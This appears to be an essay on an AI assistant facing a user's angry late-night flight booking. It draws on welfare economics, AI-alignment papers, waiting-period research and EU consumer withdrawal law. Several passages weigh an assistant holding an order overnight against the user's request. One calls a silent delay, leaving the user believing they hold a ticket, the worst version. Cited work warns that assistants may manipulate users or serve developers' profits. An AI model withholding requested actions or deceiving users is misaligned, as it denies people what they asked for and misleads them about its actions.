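Two of the three selves would rather save, but the result depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values. These three are only days apart and share nearly everything, so their weights should be almost equal, and equal weights favour flying by 5 to 4 because of the 9. If anger inflates how strongly people want things, the inflated wants count for more in the average. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object more generally that such averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes those moments one person.

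Waiting to see which choice a person ends up endorsing may not show which was better, because they might have endorsed either one after making it. Someone who emigrates may be glad to have left, even if they would have been glad to stay had they not gone. If preferences between the two lives settled which was better, each would be better than the other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosophy paper, argues that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it. On this view, the comparison is between how content the person would be abroad if they emigrated and how content they would be at home if they stayed, and how they would feel about emigrating if they never went is irrelevant.

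### What economists do when choices conflict

Economists have traditionally judged what is better for people by what they choose. This breaks down when the same person chooses the flight at 1 a.m. and the savings at 9 a.m. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel kept choice as the standard but gave up on ranking everything. They describe a choice situation by its options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. This is a circumstance such as the time of day or the wording of a question, which may affect what people choose but should not affect how an analyst evaluates the options. Their criterion is:

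x P\* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any relevant situation (X, d)

Here x P\* y means that x is better for the person than y. If they choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, neither ranks above the other.

The buyer with a β of 0.7 and later costs of 140 illustrates this. On the spot, they buy if the pleasure is worth more than 98. A week ahead, they decide to buy only if it is worth more than 140. Buying is therefore better for them above 140 and worse below 98. The purchase worth 110 falls in between, so it has no ranking. Many economists would side with the week-ahead view and call this purchase a mistake, but Bernheim and Rangel saw no general reason to give that view priority.

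The criterion can't rank taking the flight above saving the money, but it can rank a 600-euro ticket above an identical one for 640, because the user would never choose the more expensive one in either mood. The assistant should therefore at least find the cheaper ticket. But each new kind of situation can add conflicts and never removes one, so the criterion ranks fewer options as the evidence becomes more varied. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard some choices, such as a booking the user made because they wrongly believed the ticket was refundable.

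Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the broader practice of correcting choices in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. On this view, removing the errors should reveal the agent's true preferences. But suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory and reasoning, they may still want whatever they see first, because wanting cake at the sight of it needn't involve any error of reasoning, so there may be no hidden preference to find. In the same way, the user might understand everything about the flight at both times and still want to go when asked at 1 a.m. and to stay when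 asked at 9 a.m.

Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to rank holds up fairly well against this criticism because it doesn't assume a hidden ranking. Discarding choices is riskier, because an analyst who is allowed to discard mistakes could start to treat every choice made with strong emotion as a mistake. Bernheim later proposed a narrow test, under which a choice is mistaken only if the person misunderstands the options or what they lead to. By that test, a furious user who knows the price and the refund terms is not making a mistake. Sugden would rather stop measuring how well choices satisfy preferences. He values people's opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, and regards a person who changes their mind as responsible for both choices. An assistant that took this view would look for a ticket the user could cancel.

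### Why later is not the same as more reflective

The 9 a.m. preference isn't necessarily more reflective just because it comes later. The user might sleep until 8:55 and give the flight no thought. Or they might have planned the trip carefully for a month, booked it at 1 a.m. and panicked at breakfast, in which case the earlier preference is the more reflective one. Some changes don't involve reflection at all. A reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow, and nobody would call the orange the more considered choice.

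People also make later judgements knowing how things turned out. If it rains all weekend and the user regrets the trip, that regret can help them plan the next one, but it doesn't show that they chose badly. On Rawls's account, a user who thought the decision through has nothing to reproach themselves for. Whether regret counts against a decision therefore depends on what the user could have known when they made it.

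Later approval is also weak evidence, because people can grow to like whatever they end up with. A user who misses the flight because the assistant delayed may be glad by Friday, but might have been just as glad if they had gone.

Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of reflection. An assistant would learn more from knowing whether the user understood the price and refund terms, had thought about both the quarrel and the savings, and would answer the same way in another mood or if the question were worded differently. The 9 a.m. preference will often do better by these criteria, but the assistant would have to check, and a 1 a.m. preference can meet them too.

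### What researchers want assistants to aim at

Gabriel and colleagues place the dispute within a wider one about well-being. On a hedonist view, the flight is good for the user if it leaves them with more pleasure and less pain overall, whatever they wanted at any time. On a desire theory, it is good if it satisfies their preferences, which leaves open which preferences count. On an objective list theory, things like close relationships are good for people regardless of how they feel about them, so a trip that repaired a friendship could be good for a user who never wanted to go. Assistants mostly see revealed preferences, the ones people show by what they do. Gabriel and colleagues warn that an assistant that has only these to work from may serve immediate goals at the expense of long-term well-being, especially if its developer profits from that. They call the balance between short-term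 wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants, and take no position on whether assistants should try to raise well-being or only avoid harming it. They suggest, among other things, that assistants offer several plans that trade off the user's goals differently and let the user pick.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how developers should train language models, is more definite and calls on providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. To show the need for one, it cites research in which people readily took personal advice from assistants but were no better off for it. A user who turns on such a mode has in effect stated a second-order desire about which of their wants the assistant should serve. But they can presumably turn it off at 1 a.m., and the assistant would then face the same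 conflict between momentary and reflective preferences over the setting itself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a simple model of preferences can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort. Booking a flight after a quarrel is harder because the user must weigh savings against a relationship. For an assistant that helps across a person's whole life, they regard informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences account for changes that come from learning, as when the user finds out that the seat costs 300 euros on Thursday, but not for changes of value. Someone who slowly stops caring about money, or deliberately takes up a new way of life, is not better informed, so the assistant can't use information to choose between the old values and the new. If it simply optimised for the user's current preferences, it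 might manipulate the user.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should aim instead for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants and respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself. It lets those values change without steering them. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. This ideal doesn't determine whether the assistant should book the flight. It also shifts part of the problem to deciding what a good assistant would do, which people disagree about and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave for society to settle.

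Villiger's answer assumes a rational user and an unbiased AI system, and it depends on the kind of choice. In an easy choice, the options can be ranked, and AI can find them faster and predict their results better. In a hard choice, the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". The person can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good, often because they serve different kinds of value. Chang holds that a person can then create a new reason for one option by committing to it. An assistant can help by talking the choice through, or by suggesting a reason that the user recognises and adopts, but it can't make the commitment for them.

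Past behaviour does not reveal such choices. Someone who commits to tennis when football was on a par with it will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had always preferred it. An assistant that learned from this record would treat the choice as settled when the user could still decide it. Villiger therefore suggests programming assistants to flag a choice when its options differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the user's history equally well. A choice between getting away from a quarrel and saving for a kitchen could easily meet all three conditions. The assistant would then have grounds to mention both options and let the user choose, even if the user had always picked the flight before.

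## Waiting before an action takes effect

An assistant that leaves a choice to the user still has to decide how quickly to act on it. A waiting period changes only the timing. For instance, people who fill in the paperwork for a handgun get the gun some days later if they still want it.

### Where the wait falls

Letting an action take effect after a wait "if they still want it" can mean that the person has to confirm it, or that it goes ahead unless they cancel. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, by Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, describes US states that use the first rule, where gun dealers complete the sale at once and buyers come back for the gun after the wait. Buyers who change their minds can stay at home, but some buyers forget or can't get off work, so an uncollected gun doesn't prove a change of mind. An assistant that held the 640-euro flight until 9 a.m. could use either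 rule. If the user slept until noon, they would wake up without a ticket under the first rule and with one under the second.

A wait can also come before the decision, as it did for the players in Grossmann's game who learned the rules a day before choosing. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) used this design for choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. People who had to wait between learning about the choice and making it chose more patiently. The beta-delta model does not predict this if the smaller reward is still immediate when they choose, so thinking about a choice in advance seems to have an effect of its own.

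The assistant can't use this design at 1 a.m., because the user has already decided. If it asks them in the morning whether to go ahead with their order, they might stick to it just to be consistent. The assistant could get closer to a fresh decision by showing the flight again at its current fare, next to later flights and the option of staying.

### Gun purchases

The most detailed evidence on waiting periods comes from American gun laws, because states introduced and repealed them at different times. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. The waits typically lasted two to seven days. The researchers compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form,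 their model was:

log(death rate) = state + year + β × (waiting period) + γ × + other factors

The "state" term accounts for lasting differences between states, and the "year" term accounts for whatever affected the whole country in a given year. The coefficient β (unrelated to the β of present bias) then measures the change when a waiting period took effect. For gun homicides, it implied a fall of 17 percent, or about 36 fewer homicides a year in an average state.

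States that adopt a waiting period may also be taking other steps against violence. The federal Brady Act partly avoids this problem. From February 1994 to November 1998, it made many handgun buyers wait five days for a background check, and 19 states had a waiting period only because of it. Luca and colleagues again found 17 percent fewer gun homicides. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons. But the Act introduced background checks along with the waits, so the researchers had to rely on their model to separate the two effects.

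Their results for suicide were less stable. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent over the full period and by 6 percent in the Brady years. The full-period result did not hold up when the model allowed each state its own trend, and some versions of the model suggested that some people used another method instead.

Edwards and colleagues (2018) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides, no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides. They had reason to expect a larger effect on suicide than on homicide. Most criminals report getting guns through theft, from friends and relatives or in private sales, where a wait at the gun shop makes no difference. But many people who kill themselves with a gun bought it recently, and some decide within hours of first having the idea. Most people who survive a nearly lethal attempt go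 on to die of something else, so a person who collects the gun after the crisis has passed may never use it for suicide.

Luca and colleagues point out that anger passes too. They cite a study in which domestic violence rose by 10 percent after the local football team lost a game it was expected to win. Some gun homicides probably begin in this kind of anger. But cooling off alone could prevent 17 percent of gun homicides only if at least 17 percent involved a killer who was about to buy a handgun legally, which is hard to reconcile with where criminals say they get their guns. The waits may instead have deterred some people from buying a gun at all, leaving fewer guns in circulation. If so, we can learn little from the homicide result about how a few days' delay affects what a person wants.

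The research organisation RAND (2026) has finished a ten-year review of American gun policy that covers 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce overall suicides and gun homicides.

Researchers disagree about which age groups benefit most. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, argue that the usual method may have inflated earlier estimates because the laws had different effects in different places. Using another method, they found that the fall in gun suicides came largely from a 6.1 percent drop among people aged 21 to 34, and that the effect weakened with age. They attribute this to young adults being more impulsive. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects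 of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found the reverse. They estimate that gun suicides fell by 12 percent overall and by 40 percent among people aged 55 and over.

There are reasons to be cautious about the larger numbers. The 40 percent amounts to 25 fewer deaths per 100,000 older people. Even if only a fifth of the population were that old, this would lower the overall rate by 5 per 100,000, but the paper's estimate of the overall fall is only 0.92. After states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent and other suicides by 12.6 percent. A wait for guns has no obvious way of preventing suicides by other means, so something else was probably changing in those states. In an earlier version of the paper, Hadah and Compta (2025) found no statistically significant effect in the whole population. A reduction of a few percent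 in gun suicides is the safer estimate.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on the distance to the nearest state without one. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent, as ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports. The effect was strongest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait. They found no significant effect in closer counties, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025). People there can presumably drive across the border and bring a gun home the same day.

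### Is a delay a restriction?

Gun buyers and gun-rights groups have challenged the waits in court. Since 2025, US federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a delay restricts the constitutional right to keep and bear arms at all. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, a court first asks whether the Second Amendment covers the conduct a law regulates. If it does, the law must fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

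Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) describes the two main rulings on waiting periods for gun purchases. In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit held that New Mexico's seven-day wait was probably unconstitutional, because the right to keep a gun includes the right to acquire one. In April 2026 the First Circuit let Maine keep its 72-hour wait while the lawsuit continues, reasoning that buying a gun comes before keeping or carrying it. George Mocsary, a law professor at the University of Wyoming, objected that this reasoning would permit a wait of any length, or even a ban on buying guns.

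Maine passed its law after a mass shooting in Lewiston in 2023, but its main target was suicide, which accounts for about 87 percent of gun deaths in the state, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Hears Appeal in Challenge to Maine's New Waiting Period Law* (2025). Coast 93.1's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* reports that the Court declined to take the case in October 2026 and gave no reasons. Maine's wait therefore stays in force for now. In New Mexico, a district judge gave final judgment for the challengers in August, according to AccurateShooter, a website for target shooters. Knighton's *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court* (2026) reports that Colorado was defending its own three-day wait in court the same month. Because the *Bruen* test relies on history, the judges did not have to weigh the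 lives a wait might save against the delay for each buyer.

### Waits that add a journey

Abortion waiting periods are harder to interpret, because many require more than a wait. *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the research. The clearest effects were in Mississippi, where women had to attend counselling in person and then return at least 24 hours later. Abortion rates fell, more women travelled to other states, and a larger share of abortions took place in the second trimester. The review found little measurable effect where women could get the counselling by phone or post and so needed only one trip.

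Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, studied a 2015 Tennessee law that required women to make an extra visit at least 48 hours before an abortion. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by more than half. The total number appeared to fall, though the evidence for this was less conclusive. The actual delay could be much longer than 48 hours, since women had to arrange time off, transport and perhaps childcare twice, and clinics had to fit in two appointments. A two-day delay alone would not move many women into the second trimester.

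A fall in the number of abortions therefore doesn't show how many women changed their minds. Some may have decided to continue the pregnancy, while others may still have wanted an abortion but been unable to make two trips or pay for them. Those who had an abortion had it later, when it tends to be more expensive and carries more medical risk. Waiting during a pregnancy changes the person's options, whereas a handgun buyer can get the same product after a five-day wait.

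Waiting periods for divorce are similarly hard to interpret. South Korea makes couples who agree to divorce wait three months if they have children and one month if they don't, though a court can shorten the wait in urgent cases such as domestic violence. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) found that the waiting period reduced divorces. Some couples may have made up after filing in anger, while others may have stayed married because divorcing had become more trouble. We can't tell from the number of divorces alone how many couples were in each group.

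### Money and bargaining

Since October 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has required people investing with a crypto firm for the first time to wait 24 hours before the firm can make them an offer they can act on. Someone who has just heard about a coin from an excited friend gets a day for the excitement to wear off. Customers wait only once per firm, so the rule doesn't delay existing customers' trades, but it also doesn't protect them if they suddenly decide to put in their savings.

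An evaluation of the rule would have to follow the people who drop out during the 24 hours and check whether they bought the same coin somewhere else. The number of dropouts alone would not show whether the rule helps, because some of them would have lost money, some would have made it, and some may have left only because the process was annoying.

Anger can also make negotiations fail. *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) tested a 24-hour delay in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. People often reject unfair offers even though it costs them money, and anger is one explanation. Fewer players rejected unfair offers after the delay when they were bargaining over tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but the delay made no difference when they were bargaining over cash.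 At least some of those who rejected cash apparently still found the offer unacceptable a day later, and waiting can't change a considered view.

### When a delay helps

A delay has to outlast the impulse to work. The suicide evidence fits this condition best, because a crisis may last hours and the legal waiting periods last days. Hadah and colleagues also found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, although the doubts about their other estimates apply here too. A three-month wait probably won't change the mind of someone who has wanted to leave a marriage for two years.

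A wait also works better when the person has no easy substitute. Arnold and Priestley's results suggest that a wait achieves little when an alternative is a short drive away.

Whether a waiting period is worth the trouble depends mainly on how bad and how permanent the mistake would be. Nobody can reverse a suicide, so a law that prevents a small number of them could justify making many thousands of gun buyers wait. Few shopping mistakes are nearly as serious. The law makes everyone wait, but the burden varies between people. A hunter who has to come back another day loses an afternoon, while a woman who wants a gun because a former partner is threatening her may be in danger for the whole wait.

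A simple calculation brings these factors together. Let q be the chance that the user will drop the purchase during the wait and be better off for it. L is the loss they avoid in that case, and c is what the wait costs them if they still want the purchase. The wait is worthwhile on average if:

q × L > (1 − q) × c, which is the same as q > c / (c + L)

Suppose the flight would be a complete waste, so L is 640 euros, and waiting until 9 a.m. would cost 40 euros in a higher fare and lost time. Waiting is then worthwhile if q, the chance of a useful change of mind, is above 40/680, or about 6 percent. If the user has to be somewhere by morning and the delay would cost them the equivalent of 400 euros, the threshold rises to 400/1,040, or about 38 percent. If they can cancel the ticket for free until the following night, L is close to zero and the assistant should just buy it. These amounts are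 invented, and the assistant would have to guess q, but the calculation shows why the same delay can make sense for some tickets and be a nuisance for others.

### Holding an order overnight

The flight meets some of these conditions. Anger after a quarrel often fades overnight, and a non-refundable fare is hard to get back. But the user can also book directly with the airline, so a hold will work only if they accept it.

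A silent delay would be the worst version, because a user who believes they have a ticket might pack, tell their family and set an alarm. The assistant would have to say at 1 a.m. that it hasn't bought anything yet, when it will ask again, and what the user could lose by waiting. It should also let the user choose, before going to sleep, what happens if they don't answer. Someone who needs to fly at noon may want the purchase to go ahead at 9 unless they object, while someone who is half hoping to be talked out of it may want the order to lapse.

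Confirming a decision the next morning takes less effort with an assistant than under most waiting-period laws, because the user only has to answer one message instead of returning to a shop or clinic. Declining the flight is therefore better evidence of a change of mind than failing to collect a gun, since few people would abandon a flight merely because replying was too much work. But if an assistant asked about every purchase this way, its user would learn to tap "yes" without reading.

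Some other requests suit a hold better than the flight does. A resignation letter dictated after a humiliating meeting usually works just as well the next morning, so c is small, and the employer may not let the user take it back. The user can still send the letter themselves, but they might be glad of a reason not to. A hold makes less sense for a message to someone in hospital, since it may be too late to send it by morning.

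### Using the wait to think

An assistant could use the wait to help a person think, since time alone doesn't make anyone reflect. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a conversational agent for this purpose that asks questions and gives no advice. They recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as quitting a job, having a child or getting divorced. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an agent for at least ten turns.

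The agent sorts each thought into one of three main categories. Internal thoughts concern feelings and values, external ones concern facts and constraints, and experiential ones draw on the past. It then scores each category by counting the thoughts in it and their supporting details. Suppose someone with a job offer in another city writes three thoughts about their feelings, with four details between them, plus one remark about the salary with no details and nothing from experience. The scores are 7, 1 and 0. The agent then asks either about the neglected category, perhaps what lessons from the past might help, or about a thought the person has barely developed. It chooses between the two at random and updates the scores after every answer.

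Half the participants talked to this agent and half to a baseline agent that used the same language model and goals but kept no scores. In the first group, 72 percent agreed that the questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent in the second. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts (72 and 79 percent).

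The researchers also counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. With the baseline agent, people's language became more analytical whatever their initial style, and those who had begun with the most emotional language used much less of it. With the scoring agent, people mostly kept their own style and added to it. This difference matters if an assistant is meant to help users reflect without imposing a style of reflection on them. An assistant that asked only for reasons and figures would favour the user's desire to save.

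The scoring agent's scripted questions mention gut feelings, the heart and emotions outright, which weakens the comparison. People who are asked about their emotions will use more emotional words, and they may also be more likely to agree that the agent covered "heart, and gut". Ten participants across both groups complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice. Most participants had also rated their decision as fairly clear before they started. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not ask anyone to reach a decision or follow up on what people later chose, so we don't know whether a night with such an agent would lead to better decisions than sleeping on it.

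## The legal right to undo a purchase

A user who refuses to wait until 9 a.m. may still be glad to be able to cancel then. A withdrawal right makes sellers bear part of the cost when buyers change their minds, so legislators have had to decide which sellers must offer it and for how long.

### From the doorstep to the web

The right to cancel a purchase began with door-to-door sales. In Britain in the early 1960s, door-to-door salesmen often sold on hire-purchase, so the customer paid in instalments and owned the goods only after the last one. The Hire-Purchase Act 1964 gave people who signed such an agreement away from the seller's premises a few days to cancel. The Australian state of Victoria had passed a law on door-to-door sales a year earlier. In 1972 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, adopted a rule giving buyers three days to cancel sales made in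 their homes.

European legislators followed in 1985 with a directive that gave doorstep buyers at least seven days to cancel, and in 1997 they extended the right to sales by post, phone and internet. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, replaced both laws and set a single 14-day period. Its preamble justifies the right on the grounds that doorstep selling puts pressure on buyers and that distance buyers can't see the goods first. But buyers don't have to give a reason for cancelling, so the right also protects someone who ordered a jacket while angry.

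### Sending back a coat

Suppose a shopper in the EU orders a 150-euro coat online on a freezing 1 March. Before the sale, the shop must tell them that they can withdraw from the purchase, how long they have and how to do it, and supply a model withdrawal form. If the shop wants them to pay the return postage, it must warn them of that too, or it has to pay the postage itself.

The coat arrives on 5 March. The 14 days run from delivery rather than from the order, so the right lasts until the end of 19 March. If the shopper also ordered boots, the period starts only when the last item arrives. For services, it starts on the day of the contract. The weather has eighteen days to change before the coat deadline, and the shopper can try the coat on, both of which help against projection bias. But the shopper already owns the coat when deciding, and the mug experiment suggests that owners are reluctant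 to give things up.

To cancel, the shopper only has to make an unambiguous statement, for example by email. An email sent at 11:50 p.m. on 19 March is in time even if nobody reads it for three days, though the shopper may have to prove that they sent it. They then have until 2 April to post the coat back.

The shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of learning about the withdrawal, but it can keep the money until the coat arrives or the shopper proves they have posted it. If the shopper paid 150 euros for the coat and 12 for express delivery when standard delivery cost 5, they get back 155 euros.

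The shop can reduce the refund if the shopper handled the coat more than necessary to check what it is like and how it works. Trying it on in the hall is fine, but if they wear it on a skiing holiday and it loses 60 euros in value, the refund falls to 95 euros. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this limit generously in 2019, when it ruled that a buyer who had removed the protective film from a mattress could still return it. The Court compared this to trying on clothes.

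If the shop never mentions the right, the shopper has another 12 months to withdraw, until 19 March of the following year. The shop can't deduct anything for wear, so the shopper could wear the coat through most of the next winter and get all their money back. If the shop sends the missing notice on 10 June, the shopper has 14 days from that date. Suppliers of services can lose more. In 2023 the Court ruled that a householder who withdrew after an electrician had finished rewiring the house owed nothing, because the electrician had never told them about the right.

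### Three days in America, ten in Australia

American and Australian rules stay closer to the doorstep.

| | EU | United States (FTC rule) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sales | Distance sales and sales away from business premises | Sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, or $130 or more at temporary sites such as fairgrounds | Visits and phone calls the buyer did not invite, generally for sales above A$100 |
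| Time to cancel | 14 days | 3 business days | 10 business days |
| Period starts | On delivery for goods, on the day of the contract for services | After the sale | After the agreement, or after the buyer receives it in writing if they agreed by phone |
| Can the seller take payment at once? | Usually | Yes | No |

An American who orders a coat online has no federal right to change their mind, although many shops accept returns voluntarily. Three business days is enough for sales pressure to wear off, but the buyer may not have the goods by then.

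Australia's rule is partly a waiting period, because the seller can't take payment or start providing services during the ten days. A householder who signs up for a new roof on the doorstep still has their money and their old roof while they think. The EU directive generally requires member states to let the parties perform the contract during the withdrawal period. But member states can keep older bans on collecting payment for doorstep sales. They can also extend the period to 30 days when a seller turns up uninvited.

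### What a buyer cannot undo

The user in the EU who is angry at 1 a.m. might order several things for the trip, and the directive treats these purchases very differently from one another.

| Order | Can the user withdraw? |
|---|---|
| A suitcase | Yes, for 14 days after delivery |
| A suitcase engraved with their initials | No, because it is personalised |
| A box of fresh pastries for their host | No, because they spoil quickly |
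| A guidebook to download | Not once the download starts, if the user agreed to that, acknowledged losing the right and received confirmation |
| A hotel room for Friday and Saturday | No, because the booking is for specific dates |
| The 640-euro flight | No, because the right does not extend to passenger transport |

Most of these exceptions cover things that the seller couldn't easily sell again, such as luggage marked with the buyer's initials. A hotel may fill a room if the guest cancels a month ahead, but not if they cancel on the night. A seller can still sell a downloaded guidebook to other people, but the buyer could read it in an evening and then ask for a refund.

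Another exception covers goods whose price depends on financial markets. If buyers could cancel a purchase of gold coins within 14 days, they would keep the coins when gold rose and return them when it fell, so the dealer would bear the losses without sharing the gains.

Flights have both problems. An empty seat is worth nothing after take-off, and travellers could book early and cancel whenever the fare dropped. But the exclusion of passenger transport also covers a seat on a flight three months away, which the airline could easily resell. The American 24-hour rule fits these problems better, because it leaves out last-minute bookings and gives travellers little time to speculate on the fare.

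The directive does give the European user some protection before they buy the ticket. The airline must show the main details and total price directly before the order, and must clearly label the order button as creating an obligation to pay. If the label is unclear, the order doesn't bind the user. This prevents accidental purchases, but it doesn't stop a furious user who knows what the flight costs.

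If the user buys the flight and hotel together as a package, a separate directive lets them cancel before departure, though the organiser can charge a reasonable fee. This may suit travel better than a rule that gives either a full refund or nothing.

An assistant could sort the 1 a.m. orders the same way. It has little reason to question the plain suitcase, which the user can return for the price of postage, but more reason to mention the savings before booking the flight or paying for the engraving.

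### Who should pay for second thoughts

Economists have asked whether the benefits of these rights outweigh their drawbacks. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh (2000), in *Cooling-Off Periods in the Consumer Laws of the EC Member States*, considered what might go wrong in a sale without a cooling-off period. The buyer may act irrationally, or may know much less about the goods than the seller. The seller may also have what they called a situational monopoly, as when a salesman is in someone's living room and no competitor is there to offer a lower price. A few days let the buyer calm down, examine the goods and compare prices. But a buyer who can return things may also treat them carelessly, or order a dress, wear it to a wedding and send it back.

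For the flight, irrationality is the only plausible reason for a right to undo the purchase. The user can compare fares in a minute and won't find out anything about the plane by holding a ticket overnight, though by morning they may learn how much they still want to go.

Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, analysed the right as a balance between what the buyer learns by having the goods and the value the goods lose in the meantime. Suppose the shopper who paid 150 euros for the coat finds at home that it is worth only 120 to them. If the shop can resell it for 140, returning it creates 20 euros of value. If the shop can get only 60, because the coat is worn or the season is over, returning it wastes 60 euros. With a full refund, the shopper returns the coat in both cases, since 150 is more than 120. If the shop could deduct the lost value, it would refund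 140 in the first case and 60 in the second, and the shopper would return the coat only when it was worth more to the shop.

EU law does not go that far, because it lets buyers examine goods without paying for the resulting loss in value. This makes sense because buyers who had to pay for opening the box might leave it closed and keep something they would dislike. Shops probably recover part of the cost through higher prices, so customers who never return anything help pay for those who often do.

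The same balance supports a short right to cancel some flights. If a user books a seat at 1 a.m. on a plane that leaves in ten days, the seat loses almost no value by 9 a.m., and the user may have learned a lot about their own mood by then. The balance doesn't support the same right for a flight that leaves at 6 a.m. that morning, because the seat will be worthless by the time the user wakes up.

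Horst Eidenmüller argued in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011) that the law should make withdrawal rights mandatory only where something, such as pressure from a doorstep seller, has distorted the buyer's preferences. For ordinary distance sales, he preferred to let buyers choose between a contract with the right and a cheaper one without it. People who know their size in a brand of jeans could then avoid paying for other people's returns.

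Airlines already offer this choice when they sell refundable and non-refundable tickets. Suppose the refundable version of the 640-euro flight costs 60 euros more. A user who thinks there is a 5 percent chance they will cancel values the refund at 0.05 × 640 = 32 euros and declines it. If the real chance is 20 percent, the refund is worth 128 euros and they should have bought it. An angry user is likely to make this mistake, because projection bias makes them too sure that they will still want to go. An optional right therefore works poorly for the people who most need it, unless they choose it while calm. A user could tell their assistant in advance to pay up to 10 percent extra for a refundable fare on anything it books late at night.

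Sellers also change their prices in response to the law, so in Michel and Stenzel's model neither a waiting rule nor a return right always leaves consumers better off. A simplified example shows how a return right can fail to help. Suppose a gadget costs nothing to make, and half its buyers will find it worth 100 euros and the other half 40, but nobody knows which half they are in until they try it. Without returns, everyone expects a value of 70 euros, and the seller charges that much. Half the buyers end up 30 euros better off and half 30 euros worse off, so buyers gain nothing on average.

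Now suppose the law gives buyers a free right to return the gadget. The seller could charge 40 euros and have everyone keep it, but earns more by charging 100, an average of 50 euros per buyer, even though half of them return it. At that price the disappointed buyers no longer lose 30 euros, but no buyer gains anything. If the disappointed half valued the gadget at 60 instead, the seller would earn more by charging 60 and selling to everyone, and buyers would gain 20 euros on average. The right therefore makes buyers better off on average in the second case, but only evens out their results in the first.

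The example leaves out competition, which would limit how far the seller could raise the price. It also assumes that buyers correctly estimate the gadget's average value. If sales pressure had convinced them all that it was worth 90 euros, they would have paid 90 and lost an average of 20 each. The return right would have prevented that loss, even at a price of 100. This supports Eidenmüller's view that the case for a mandatory right is strongest where something has distorted the buyer's judgement.

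### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required online traders to provide a withdrawal function, often called a withdrawal button. According to Better Regulation's *Article 11a* (2023), its label must read "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and traders must keep the function available and easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes two steps, in which the buyer states that they want to withdraw and then confirms it. Buyers can still withdraw by email or form, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the rules also bind businesses outside the EU that sell to EU consumers.

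With the button, the shopper no longer has to search for an address or write an email, but still has to pack the coat and take it to the post office. For a subscription, which has nothing to send back, the button removes most of the work. It doesn't extend the right to purchases the directive excludes, so the user won't find a button for the flight.

### What the November 2026 proposal would change

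On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of consumer laws. The main one, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), deals with manipulative design and, among other things, purchases through AI agents. The package also includes a simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, which would make what the Commission calls "targeted amendments" to the Consumer Rights Directive. EUbusiness's *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports a narrow change to withdrawal, which would clarify the rules on how consumers can cancel digital media subscriptions within the withdrawal period.

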